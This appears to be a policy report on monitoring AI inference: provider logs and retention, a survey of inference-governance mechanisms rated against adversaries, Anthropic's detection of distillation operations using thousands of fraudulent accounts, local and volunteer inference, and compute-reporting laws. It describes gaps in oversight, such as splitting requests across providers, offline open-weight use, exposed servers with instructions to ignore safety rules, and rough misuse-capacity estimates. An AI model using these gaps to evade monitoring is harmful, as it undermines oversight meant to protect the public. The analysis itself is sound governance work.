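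Another way to check a chip count is to estimate how many chips a country's AI services would need. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up China's legal purchases, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented Western capacity to get about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A companion ChinaTalk article estimated 2.8 million from workloads. Its author describes the workload method as less precise and more dependent on guesswork, so the close match could be a coincidence.

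Chip rental is harder to count than smuggling because the chips never cross a border. At the hearing, committee chairman Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Such rental is generally legal, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves it out. In the May 2026 analysis of cloud rental, estimates of how many H100-equivalents Chinese companies might have access to ranged from 670,000 to 9 million. The cloud companies have not published the true figure, if they know it.

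## What commercial providers record about accounts and requests

Companies that sell access to models know far more about inference than an outsider can learn from satellite images or a power meter. They receive the text of every request and know which account to bill for it. A provider can therefore measure how much a customer uses a model and, while it keeps the text, find out what the customer uses it for.

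### What arrives with a request

When a business sends a request, the provider's software first checks a secret key that identifies the account. The account has a payment method and usually a company name attached. Some providers collect more identifying information. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern inference, notes that Anthropic collects identity documents or biometric data in certain circumstances. The software then routes the request to a region, counts the tokens and returns the count with the answer. Anthropic separately counts prompt, answer, cached and reasoning tokens, the last of which the model generates before it answers.

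If the model calls a tool, such as a web search or a terminal command, the call is part of its output, so the provider has that too. How much the provider learns about the result depends on who runs the tool. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic runs web searches on its own servers, but terminal commands run on the customer's machines. Anthropic learns the result of a terminal command only if the customer's software sends it back to the model.

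| Record | Evidence of volume | Evidence of purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Account and payment | Basis for adding up one customer's requests | Some, if the customer gave a true name and business |
| Time | How fast requests arrive | Little, though accounts that work in step may have one owner |
| Tokens | The best measure | Almost none |
| Region | How requests divide among places | Almost none |
| Prompts and answers | Their length | The best evidence, though customers can lie about their reasons |
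| Tool calls | How many actions the model takes | What the model does outside the conversation |

Token counts give a much better estimate of computation than a building's power draw, because the provider knows which model answered each request and can apply the 2N rule directly.

Payment records alone are less useful because the same bill can cover very different amounts of use. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million prompt tokens and $50 per million answer tokens, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). A $1,000 bill could cover 100 million prompt tokens or 20 million answer tokens, or even more tokens if many came from the cache.

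A provider often needs to see more than one request to infer a user's purpose. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, who heads product policy at OpenAI, gave the example of a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question could come from the company's own security staff, and even together they might indicate either an attack or ordinary security work. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* reports that Anthropic's automated checks can recognize espionage and data extortion only across many requests. A provider that examines each request and then discards it would miss such patterns.

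### Ansari's 20 mechanisms

Ansari, of the University of Chester, surveyed 20 mechanisms for regulating inference instead of training: six for monitoring, seven for verifying that the monitoring is truthful, and seven for enforcing rules. Ansari rated each one against documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and, in less detail, Amazon's cloud business AWS, mostly as it stood on May 22, 2026. A mechanism counts as "currently deployable" if a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially.

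Fifteen of the 20 mechanisms passed that test. Four of them are for monitoring. Another seven are all the enforcement mechanisms: access licenses, output filters, limits on where a model runs, rate limits, permission rules for agents, isolated environments for tools, and ways to suspend a customer or withdraw a model. The other four are for verification: signed tool calls, reports of capability tests, records of the sources a model retrieved, and reasoning that people can read.

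Ansari expects two of the remaining five, attested hardware for inference and logs of a model's experts, within two or three years. Cryptographic proofs and hardware-backed certificates for each answer need perhaps five to ten years of research. Ansari rates energy reports for each request as speculative.

"Currently deployable" describes a product feature, which may be much less than a regulator needs. For example, Ansari's definition of account identification includes access to the logs for regulators or auditors, but the documentation cited for it mostly describes identity checks, security certificates, and logs for customers' own administrators.

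These are the six monitoring mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Rating | What the providers offer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per request | Deployable | A count with every response |
| Cached and reasoning tokens | Deployable | Separate counts for each |
| Account identity and request tracing | Deployable | Account checks and audit logs |
| Region of each request | Deployable | Routing settings and some regional logs |
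| Experts used by a mixture-of-experts model | Near-term | Nothing that customers can see |
| Energy per request | Speculative | Nothing |

Counts of reasoning tokens help track inference scaling, which means using more computation on each task to get better answers. Two accounts may each use a billion tokens a month, one for millions of short replies and the other for a few thousand very long attempts at hard problems. The average number of tokens per request would distinguish them, but it would not show what the problems were.

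Logs of which experts a model uses might offer a hint about the type of request. Ansari suggests that they could separate programming from factual questions, for example, without anyone reading the text. But the choice of experts can also reveal users' text, so these logs could need almost as much protection as the conversations.

The region logs record routing, but not which chip processed a request. According to OpenAI's documentation, customers can choose among ten regions for storing their data, but for seven of them, including Japan and the United Kingdom, OpenAI does not promise to run the model in the same region. A Japanese company could have its data stored in Japan while OpenAI processes its requests on a chip on another continent. Ansari found that Google Cloud customers can log requests to other companies' models only if they choose a specific region, not if they let Google route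 requests worldwide.

None of the four providers reports energy per request. Data centers meter their power and chips report their own, but the providers do not connect these readings to individual requests. To do so, they would need a rule for dividing a server's energy among the many answers it generates at once. Ansari keeps energy per request on the list partly because European rules on data-center energy may require such figures. But the figures would add little to token counts as a measure of work, because the energy per operation varies so much.

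### Who could defeat these mechanisms

Ansari also rated the mechanisms against people who might try to defeat them: the model's developer, the operator that runs it, a user, and someone who retrains it. Each could have low, medium or state-level resources. Ansari's term for the operator is "deployer". The table gives the number of mechanisms, out of 20, that Ansari considers adequate against users and operators:

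| Resources | Against a user | Against an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| State-level | 3 | 0 |

Of the 20 mechanisms, 17 are inadequate against a state-level operator and three (attested hardware, signed tool calls and rate limits) are partly effective. Most of the 20 depend on a provider that counts honestly and applies its own rules, but a state can run a model on its own machines without an outside provider. Ansari argues that such an operator would still need a commercial platform to reach commercial scale. A country with its own large data centers would not, so even the partial rating for rate limits looks generous.

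People who can retrain a model can remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests, but they cannot disable a separate filter or reverse an account suspension unless they also control the platform. Ansari's scores do not account for these controls outside the model, so they may understate what a provider can do against a customer with a retrained model.

One author made all the ratings. A second rater checked seven of the 20 readiness ratings, agreed on five, and was one step stricter on signed tool calls and readable reasoning. With the stricter ratings, 13 mechanisms would count as deployable instead of 15. Ansari reports an agreement score of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, but the score falls to 0.53 if near misses count as full disagreements. The second rater did not check the 240 ratings against adversaries.

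The survey also relies on what providers write about their products and does not test them. Some of its entries conflict. The summary table lists OpenAI as offering monitoring by region, but according to the detailed description, OpenAI's standard platform has no native version. Providers' documentation also changes quickly. Ansari's copy from May listed a 60-day retention period for the most advanced models on Google Cloud, but Google Cloud's current page lists 30 days.

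### How long providers keep the text

In late 2026, the providers' own pages gave these periods for business customers:

| Service | How long the provider keeps prompts and answers | Option to keep nothing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 30 days by default | With OpenAI's approval |
| Anthropic, most models | No more than 30 days | By agreement |
| Anthropic, Fable and Mythos models | At least 30 days | Temporary, for eligible customers |
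| Google Cloud, most of Google's own models | Suspicious prompts only, up to 90 days | Customers with a master agreement are exempt by default |
| Google Cloud, Fable, Mythos and several OpenAI models | Up to 30 days | For some models, with the developer's approval |
| AWS, Fable models | Up to 30 days | For eligible customers until December 31, 2026 |

Anthropic uses the label Covered Models for its Fable and Mythos models, whose abilities create a higher risk of misuse. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires conversations with these models to be kept for at least 30 days wherever customers use them, including on other companies' clouds. Anthropic's API documentation says that conversations with its other models are not kept by default, so 30 days is an upper limit for those models.

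Providers keep flagged conversations longer than others. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* lists a retention period of two years for the text of these conversations and seven years for the scores from its automated checks. Anthropic may keep flagged text for two years even if the customer has a zero-retention agreement. OpenAI also keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, regardless of the customer's settings.

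Zero retention applies only to text, so a provider may still keep other records. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* explains that when Google stops storing prompts and answers for OpenAI's models, it still records token counts and response times. A provider can therefore know exactly how much a zero-retention customer used a model but be unable to check later what the customer used it for.

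Limits on log retention matter for long operations. If a provider keeps logs for 30 days and discovers a suspicious account after 90, it has the text from the last 30 days, plus anything it had already flagged. Billing records would still cover the whole period, so an investigator could establish how much the account used the model from the start, but would have to infer the account's purpose in the first two months from its activity in the third.

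OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a customer if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. Its staff may then read requests that its software flags. But OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing first, so the extra records begin only after the customer knows about them.

### One operation with thousands of accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) described three operations that had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Distillation means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. It is a common and often legitimate method, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors to use Claude this way, and the company does not sell access in China. It attributed the operations to three Chinese developers:

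| Developer | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronized requests, shared payment methods, technical details that led to individual researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million, through hundreds of accounts | Technical details that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Technical details, and timing that matched the company's public product plans |

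The technical details were metadata, which is information about a request other than its text. Anthropic also compared IP addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

The volume would not have attracted attention. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a month. If the answers averaged 1,000 tokens, all three operations together produced about 16 billion tokens. The 1,000-site service in the earlier example processes that many in 23 minutes. Even at 10,000 tokens per exchange, which is more realistic for long programming tasks, the service would need less than four hours.

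Anthropic found the operations through patterns across accounts. One typical prompt, harmless on its own, asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. But hundreds of accounts sent tens of thousands of variations, all focused on the same narrow skill, which looked like an effort to collect training data. To notice this, Anthropic needed the text of the prompts and a way to link the accounts, and token counts for single accounts would have provided neither.

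Anthropic gives no start or discovery dates, so readers cannot calculate how long detection took. But Anthropic found the MiniMax operation while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected almost half its requests to it within 24 hours. The operation still reached 13 million exchanges, which suggests that Anthropic either found it late or let it continue for a while to observe it.

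The evidence comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter because it competes with the three developers. It also uses the case to argue for export controls on chips. Its post includes no records that an outsider could check. The figures cover only the accounts that Anthropic managed to link, so they don't measure how many similar operations it missed.

An account therefore does not reliably identify the person or company using it. Anthropic describes a single reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Someone other than the owner can also use a genuine account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions misuse by people who had stolen the credentials of business customers.

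### Why no provider has the whole record

If a customer uses several providers, the evidence of their purpose may be split among them. In OpenAI's example, one provider might receive the question about the software weakness and another the question about remote access, and neither would have much reason for concern.

Different companies may hold the records for a single model. Customers can reach Claude through Anthropic, Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic processes the data for its own service and for some of the cloud versions, but AWS processes the data on Amazon Bedrock, its service for running many companies' models. For every Claude model before Fable 5, prompts and answers on Bedrock stayed inside AWS, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic could not have compared those requests with the ones it received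 directly, and the distillation operations used both routes.

The data-sharing arrangement for Fable 5 has already changed once. When the model came out in June 2026, InfoQ reported that Bedrock customers had to let AWS send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* now states that AWS stores and processes the text itself and does not share it with the developer. Google's page still states that Fable 5 customers must share their data with Anthropic, while Anthropic's documentation states that the data stays in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's software analyzes the logs there. A regulator who wanted all the records for one model would first have to find out which company held them at the time.

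Many customers also have users of their own, and a company that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's models may send the requests of a million people through one account. OpenAI makes customers with zero retention responsible for ensuring that their users follow its rules, so the company that built the chatbot may hold the only evidence about an individual user. Anthropic lets businesses send it profiles of their end customers, which could help it tell those customers apart. If someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, no provider receives the requests.

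### Pooling records and the privacy objection

Providers could close some of these gaps by pooling what they know. Anthropic has begun to share technical indicators of distillation with other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities. A government could use token counts to add up one customer's use across providers, if the customer used the same name everywhere. Payment details and internet addresses would help it find accounts with a common owner. To learn the purpose of that use, it would need the providers' alerts or the conversations.

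Conversations are much more sensitive than records of a training run. They can include medical questions, legal advice, trade secrets and ideas that people have told nobody else. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to surveillance of communications rather than to financial reporting, and considers it unsettled whether privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR would allow enough monitoring for effective enforcement. Monitoring is harder still when the user, the provider and the data center are in three different countries, which may have different privacy laws.

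The objection also concerns false alarms. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent, and its software flags all of those and 1% of the others. It would flag about 124,000 accounts, and four out of five would belong to people who had done nothing wrong. If the providers pooled conversations, many more strangers could read them.

Stored text can also reach people it wasn't meant for. Thieves can steal it, and courts can order a company to keep it. OpenAI promises to delete API logs after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them, and it repeated that exception when it responded to The New York Times's demands for data.

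There is a political argument for allowing some monitoring of requests. Most countries have few large AI data centers, so they cannot do much about training. Ansari argues that much of the world can influence AI effectively only through rules on how people use models. If privacy law ruled out all monitoring of requests, those countries would lose most of that influence.

Pressure from business customers has already led Anthropic to partly relax its data retention rule. When Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention in June 2026, it expected the decision to be unpopular but considered it essential for detecting attacks that span many requests. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models under that rule, and that Microsoft restricted their internal use. By September,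 Anthropic was offering eligible customers temporary zero retention. Despite the article's title, the 30-day minimum remains the default, including for Fable 5.2, which came out in November.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both designed systems meant to find patterns of misuse without giving their staff access to the text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which keeps the text on the customer's own infrastructure or in storage that only the customer can decrypt. Software searches related requests for signs of misuse. OpenAI receives each alert's category and severity, while the customer receives the full alert and can choose to share the text. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards also keeps the logs in the customer's cloud account, but sends the alerts to the customer's own staff for review.

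These designs address much of the privacy objection, but they also divide the text among more owners, so a government or rival provider that wanted to compare conversations would have to ask each customer. OpenAI could still notice if several customers set off the same kind of alert in the same week. Anthropic might be able to make similar comparisons because it operates the detection software, but its announcement does not describe any that link separate customers.

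Sending alerts to the customer works well if an employee is misusing the model or a thief has stolen a password, but not if the customer's own management is responsible, because the alert then goes to the people behind the misuse. Anthropic reduces that risk by limiting the program to eligible organizations, and it still checks every request in real time. However, these checks examine requests as they arrive, and the most serious misuse may be visible only across many requests.

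## Inference on personal devices, private servers and volunteer networks

A person who downloads an open-weight model can run it without an account, a bill or a provider's logs. Ansari treats this use as a gap in the survey's coverage and does not rate it separately. The gap's size depends on what private machines can do and how many people use them.

### What fits on a laptop

The machine needs enough memory to hold the weights. Because it reads all the active weights for each new token, its speed depends mainly on its memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can read from memory per second. Two formulas give a first estimate:

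memory for the weights = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

highest speed = memory bandwidth ÷ data read per token

One example is Qwen3.8 27B, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026. It uses all 27 billion of its parameters for every token. Apple's top MacBook Pro, with an M5 Max chip, has 128 GB of memory and a memory bandwidth of 614 GB per second, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026).

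| Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights | Highest speed on the MacBook |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 54 GB | 11 tokens per second |
| 8 | 27 GB | 23 tokens per second |
| 4 | About 15 GB | 41 tokens per second |

Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits each, and other people then publish compressed copies. In a four-bit copy, each weight can take only 16 values. The formula gives 13.5 GB for a four-bit copy of Qwen3.8 27B, but the file is larger because it also stores scaling factors shared by groups of weights. The 15 GB in the table is the size that *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* lists for the previous version, which has the same number of parameters. Compressing a model of this kind to four bits typically lowers its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, by 1 to 3 points. The previous version scored 46.

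Actual speeds are lower than these limits. For a 70-billion-parameter model on the previous MacBook, the formula gives about 14 tokens per second, while the article reports 8 to 12. With a similar shortfall, Qwen3.8 27B would run at about 24 to 36 tokens per second. Once a text passes about 10,000 tokens, speed drops by another 30% to 50%.

Long texts also need memory for the KV cache. According to Qwen, Alibaba's model team, only 16 of the model's 64 layers use conventional attention, and each of these stores four keys and four values of 256 numbers for every token. That makes 32,768 numbers per token, or about 66 kilobytes at two bytes each. A text of 262,144 tokens, the longest the model handles without adjustment, would need about 17 GB. The weights and cache together would use a quarter of the laptop's memory.

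Mixture-of-experts models run faster because the chip reads only the experts each token uses. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has 117 billion parameters, but only 5.1 billion are active, so it produces 40 to 60 tokens per second on the previous MacBook. Classmethod (2026), a software company's blog, tested a model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer from NVIDIA. It reports 108 tokens per second, using software that sped up the model by predicting several tokens ahead.

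The largest open-weight models are still too big for a laptop. DeepSeek's V4-Pro would need about 800 GB even at four bits per parameter. The smaller V4 Flash, with 284 billion parameters, fits on the MacBook only because a programmer compressed most of its experts to about two bits, which reduced the file to 80.8 GB.

At 30 tokens per second, the MacBook could generate about 2.6 million tokens a day. Matching the 1,000-site service's trillion tokens a day would take almost 390,000 of these laptops, each working on one answer at a time. A single laptop is more than enough for one person, but running a large public service this way would make little sense.

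### How far local models trail the frontier

Epoch AI compared models that fit on an RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card that costs less than $2,500, with the best models available. It found that the card could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a Qwen model with about 30 billion parameters scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2025, one point more than OpenAI's o1 had scored the previous December. The data end in August 2025, so the comparison excludes the models people download now.

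More recent scores suggest a similar or shorter lag. Willison (2026) noted in August that Qwen3.8 27B had scored 52 on the index, one point behind a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached a similar level in about March, judging by a comparison based on the same index in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). The 27-billion-parameter model was therefore about five months behind. Claude Opus 5, the best model at the time, scored 63 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

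The small model falls much further behind the leader on the current version of the index, which includes long programming, office and science tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gives it a score of 20, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November. That is 31% of the leader's score, down from 83% on the old tests. Part of the drop comes from newer frontier models, but the change in tests probably accounts for much of it. Small models do well on short questions with clear answers but have more trouble completing a long task without a serious mistake.

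Developers' own comparisons need similar care. Qwen reported that the model beat Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model from February 2026, by 61.7 to 53.4 on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test. But Qwen corrected some of the test's problems before running its own models, and used Anthropic's published score for Opus. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Opus led by 40.0 to 30.8.

Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimize them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer. *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on private tests, concludes that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest. If that applies to small models as well, the five-month lag would be about ten months. The analysis also mentions that some companies that host open models run them badly, which lowers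 the models' scores and makes the gap look larger than it is.

For high-impact use, a model's skill at a dangerous task matters more than its average score. The best measurements concern hacking, and they cover open-weight models of any size:

| Measurement | Model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

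In AISI's internal tests of earlier open-weight models, the lag was 6 to 10 months. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, agrees that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, so its weights alone would take almost 380 GB at four bits per parameter. That is too much for a gaming card, but a company could run the model on a private server.

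Two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has measured. If a lag of six to seven months also held for these jumps, open-weight models would have reached that level around October or November, though a large jump may take longer to copy than steady progress. A model that fits on a gaming card would take longer, but nobody has published a comparable measurement for consumer hardware.

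Local models can also improve without anyone buying new hardware. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the MacBook's maximum memory stayed at 128 GB, but the index score of the best model that would fit rose from 10 to 47. Someone who bought the laptop in 2024 could have had most of that improvement by downloading newer models, which would not show up in records of chip sales.

### How many people run models themselves

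Large providers still process most language model requests in cloud data centers, according to *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), which examines how much of this work could move to local devices. The study tested more than 20 local models on eight kinds of accelerator, using a million real chat and reasoning requests. It found that models with fewer than 20 billion active parameters could compete with frontier models on many of the tasks, but that cloud accelerators running the same local models delivered at least 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as local chips. The study shows that many requests could run locally, but it does not count how many already do.

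Anyone can reach some private servers over the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports a joint scan with Censys, a company that maps internet-connected machines. Over 293 days, the scan found 175,108 hosts in 130 countries running Ollama, a popular program for open-weight models.

That total is much larger than the number running at any one time. More than a third of the hosts appeared only once. About 23,000 appeared more than 100 times and accounted for 76% of all observations. Home internet addresses often change, so the scan may also have counted some machines more than once. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025), a snapshot from September 2025, found only 10,600 public hosts, of which 1,500 answered a test question. More than a quarter did not use Ollama's usual port (the numbered channel on which a program accepts connections), so a scan that checked only that port would have missed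 them.

The scans also miss a much larger group, the people who left the default settings unchanged. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, and the owner has to change a setting to open it to the internet. The scans therefore mostly count people who made an unusual choice or a mistake. They leave out other programs for running models, too, and servers that companies keep behind a firewall. Nobody knows what share of all local installations is exposed, so the count cannot be used to estimate the total.

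The hosts that the researchers found give some idea of what people run. The most common model families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, all well behind the frontier, and the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters. Four-bit formats made up 72% of all the versions found, compressed or not. Almost half of the hosts offered tool calling, which lets a model operate other software. At least 201 hosts had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety rules, though the researchers could see these only when a server exposed them.

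If each of the 23,000 persistent exposed hosts produced 30 tokens per second all day, together they would generate about 60 billion tokens, or 6% of the 1,000-site service's daily total. This rough estimate is probably too high, because many of the machines are slower or run only part of the time. But even a tenth of that would be 6 billion tokens a day, while the distillation operations that Anthropic discovered may have involved only about 16 billion in total.

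Download counts show interest in a model but not how much it is used, since automated systems may download the same file repeatedly, and a company can download it once and copy it to a thousand servers. Sales of laptops and graphics cards show how many machines could run a model but not who has installed one, and most buyers want the hardware for other purposes.

### Downloadable models in business

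Companies are another source of demand. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) describes a report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees. The chairs found that American startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, effective and easy to customize. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor. They consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years.

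The report is evidence that businesses use these models, but it does not show where the models run. A company that chooses an open-weight model can still pay a provider to host it. Artificial Analysis lists ten providers that host Qwen3.8 27B, including Alibaba's own cloud service. These providers process requests on their servers, so they can count tokens and identify customers much as OpenAI or Anthropic can.

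If a company runs a model itself, on its own servers or rented ones, it may hold the only records of the requests. A regulator could require the company to keep those records and hand them over, because the company has an address, staff and something to lose. A large company's private servers are therefore much easier to oversee than a home computer.

### Volunteer networks

Someone who lacks the memory for a large model can borrow other people's machines. Petals, a research system that Borzunov and colleagues introduced in 2022, divides a model's layers among volunteers:

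1. Each volunteer's computer loads several consecutive layers and announces them in a directory that the participants maintain together.
2. The user's software picks a chain of computers that between them hold every layer.
3. The user's computer turns the text into lists of numbers and sends them to the start of the chain. Each machine applies its layers and passes on the result.
4. The user's computer receives the final result, chooses the next token and starts again.

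Borzunov and colleagues reported about one token per second for BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on consumer graphics cards. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer takes about 17 minutes. Passing data through a chain of ten computers, at 50 milliseconds per transfer, would add half a second to every token, however fast the graphics cards are.

The directory lists the machines and the layers they hold, which is enough for a monitor to identify the model and estimate the network's capacity, but it does not contain the users' text. The volunteers' machines process intermediate values calculated from that text, and the developers of Petals warned that volunteers might be able to use these values to reconstruct what a user wrote. A monitor could therefore join the network and observe some of the traffic, but this would raise the same privacy problems as any other way of reading people's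 conversations.

Some volunteer networks might instead use a central coordinator to assign each request to a machine. The coordinator would need to track which machines were available. If it paid volunteers or limited free use, it would also need accounts and a record of how much work was done. Its records could then resemble those of a commercial provider, although users might not have given their real names.

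### A private machine with no coordinator

A MacBook running Qwen3.8 27B needs no directory of other computers, because the whole model is in its memory. It can run offline once the owner has the file, so the owner controls the only records of the conversations. Purchase and download records do little to help monitors, because millions of people buy laptops and download files for ordinary reasons.

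An outsider may still notice what the user does with the answers. If the model controls a program that attacks a company's network, the company can record the attack. If it writes fraudulent emails, the recipients and their email services have copies. These records appear only after the user has acted and usually do not show which model was used or where it ran.

Exposed servers make tracing even harder because a stranger may be using someone else's machine. An attacker can send requests to an open Ollama server without an account, and if the server can also call tools, the attacker's activity may appear to come from the owner's home address. SentinelLABS could not classify the type of network for 19% of the hosts. Even when investigators find the owner of a home server, there may be no cloud company that can shut it down.

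The models come from far fewer places than the servers. SentinelLABS found that Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 ranked first, second and third by number of hosts, observations and days online. This gives developers more influence than anyone else over what private machines can do, but mostly before release, when they can test a model and decide whether to publish it. Once people have copied the weights, developers cannot withdraw them or see how people use them.

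### Large budgets and small ones

The best results now often require a lot of inference, which is one reason to worry less about private machines. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that this need for inference makes open weights somewhat less important, since people who download a model must still pay to run it. Ord also argues that it could increase the risk from misuse that needs high performance on only a few tasks.

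Qwen3.8 27B shows both the value of extra computation and its limits. Artificial Analysis tested it at four levels of reasoning:

| Reasoning | Index score | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 10 | 13.3 minutes |
| Low | 16 | 19.7 minutes |
| Medium | 18 | 23.3 minutes |
| Highest | 20 | 28.8 minutes |

Turning reasoning on and raising it to the highest level doubled the score and took about twice as long. But the last nine minutes added only four points, and a score of 20 is still far below the frontier. More reasoning of this kind probably would not let a laptop match the best closed models.

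The times come from hosted versions of the model, which produced 64 tokens per second at the highest level, or about 110,000 tokens per task. A laptop that writes 30 tokens per second would need roughly an hour to produce that many, plus time to read prompts. Running continuously, it could make about 700 such attempts in a month. A data center could make them all in the time of one, so large budgets matter a great deal to anyone in a hurry or with many problems to solve, but less to someone who can wait a month for one good result.

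Extra attempts help most when the user can tell which one succeeded. A program can check whether an attack works on a copy of some software, so a hacker could leave a model running and return to a tested result. Someone seeking instructions for a biological weapon can't test them this way on a computer. Seven hundred answers would be of limited use to someone who didn't know which were correct, and a more knowledgeable model would help that person more than a larger budget.

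The need for volume also varies widely between harmful uses. These estimates again assume 30 tokens per second on one laptop:

| Use | What it needs | What one laptop could do |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing or spam | Many short messages of modest quality | About 8,600 messages of 300 tokens a day |
| A chatbot for a million people, each receiving ten 1,000-token answers a day | About 10 billion tokens a day | 0.03% of the work |
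| Distillation of a closed model | Large numbers of that model's own answers | Nothing without access through a provider |
| An attack on one company's software | A skilled model and perhaps many attempts | Hundreds of long attempts in a month |
| Technical help with a biological weapon | A few correct answers | A thousand 1,000-token answers in about nine hours |

Phishing requires many messages but very little computation. At the assumed speed, the 23,000 persistent Ollama hosts could generate about 200 million phishing messages a day, far more than most criminals could deliver without email companies noticing. Limits on sending messages would therefore probably do more to prevent phishing than limits on chips.

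Large chatbots and distillation are much easier for a compute monitor or provider to find, because they need either a large fleet or continued access to a closed model. A private user who wants to attack one company or get help with a weapon is limited mainly by the quality of the model. If an open-weight model becomes good enough, that user could run it on a machine that no monitor has a reason to inspect. Artificial Analysis already ranks newer small models above Qwen3.8 27B. One of the leaders in its comparison of small open-weight models, *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*, is Qwen4 35B A3B, which uses only 3 billion parameters per token and takes about half as long per task.

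## What compute-reporting laws count

Laws that regulate advanced AI usually set a training-compute threshold, a total of training FLOP above which legal duties begin, and place those duties mainly on the company that trained the model. These thresholds do not cover a business that only downloads a finished model and runs it on 1,000 servers, however many requests it handles.

### Where the thresholds are

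The best-known American threshold was in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It told the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from companies developing or planning to develop powerful general-purpose models (Federal Register, 2023). Until the Secretary set other criteria, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences, such as DNA. Companies had to report their training activities, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and how the model performed in safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

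The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Models above it count as posing "systemic risk", and their developers have to assess and reduce that risk. A Code of Practice explains in detail how they can comply.

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and sets stricter rules for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The amended text of New York's RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies these definitions almost word for word. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and the amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes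 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act is not yet in force; the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) gives its effective date as January 1, 2027.

| Rule | What is counted | Who reports | When | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order, models (revoked) | Over 10²⁶ training operations, or 10²³ for biological data | Developers, including those still planning a model | On an ongoing basis | The federal government |
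| US order, clusters (revoked) | Capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second in one data center | Whoever acquires, builds or holds the cluster | No fixed date in the order | The Commerce Department |
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ training FLOP | The developer | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it | The European Commission |
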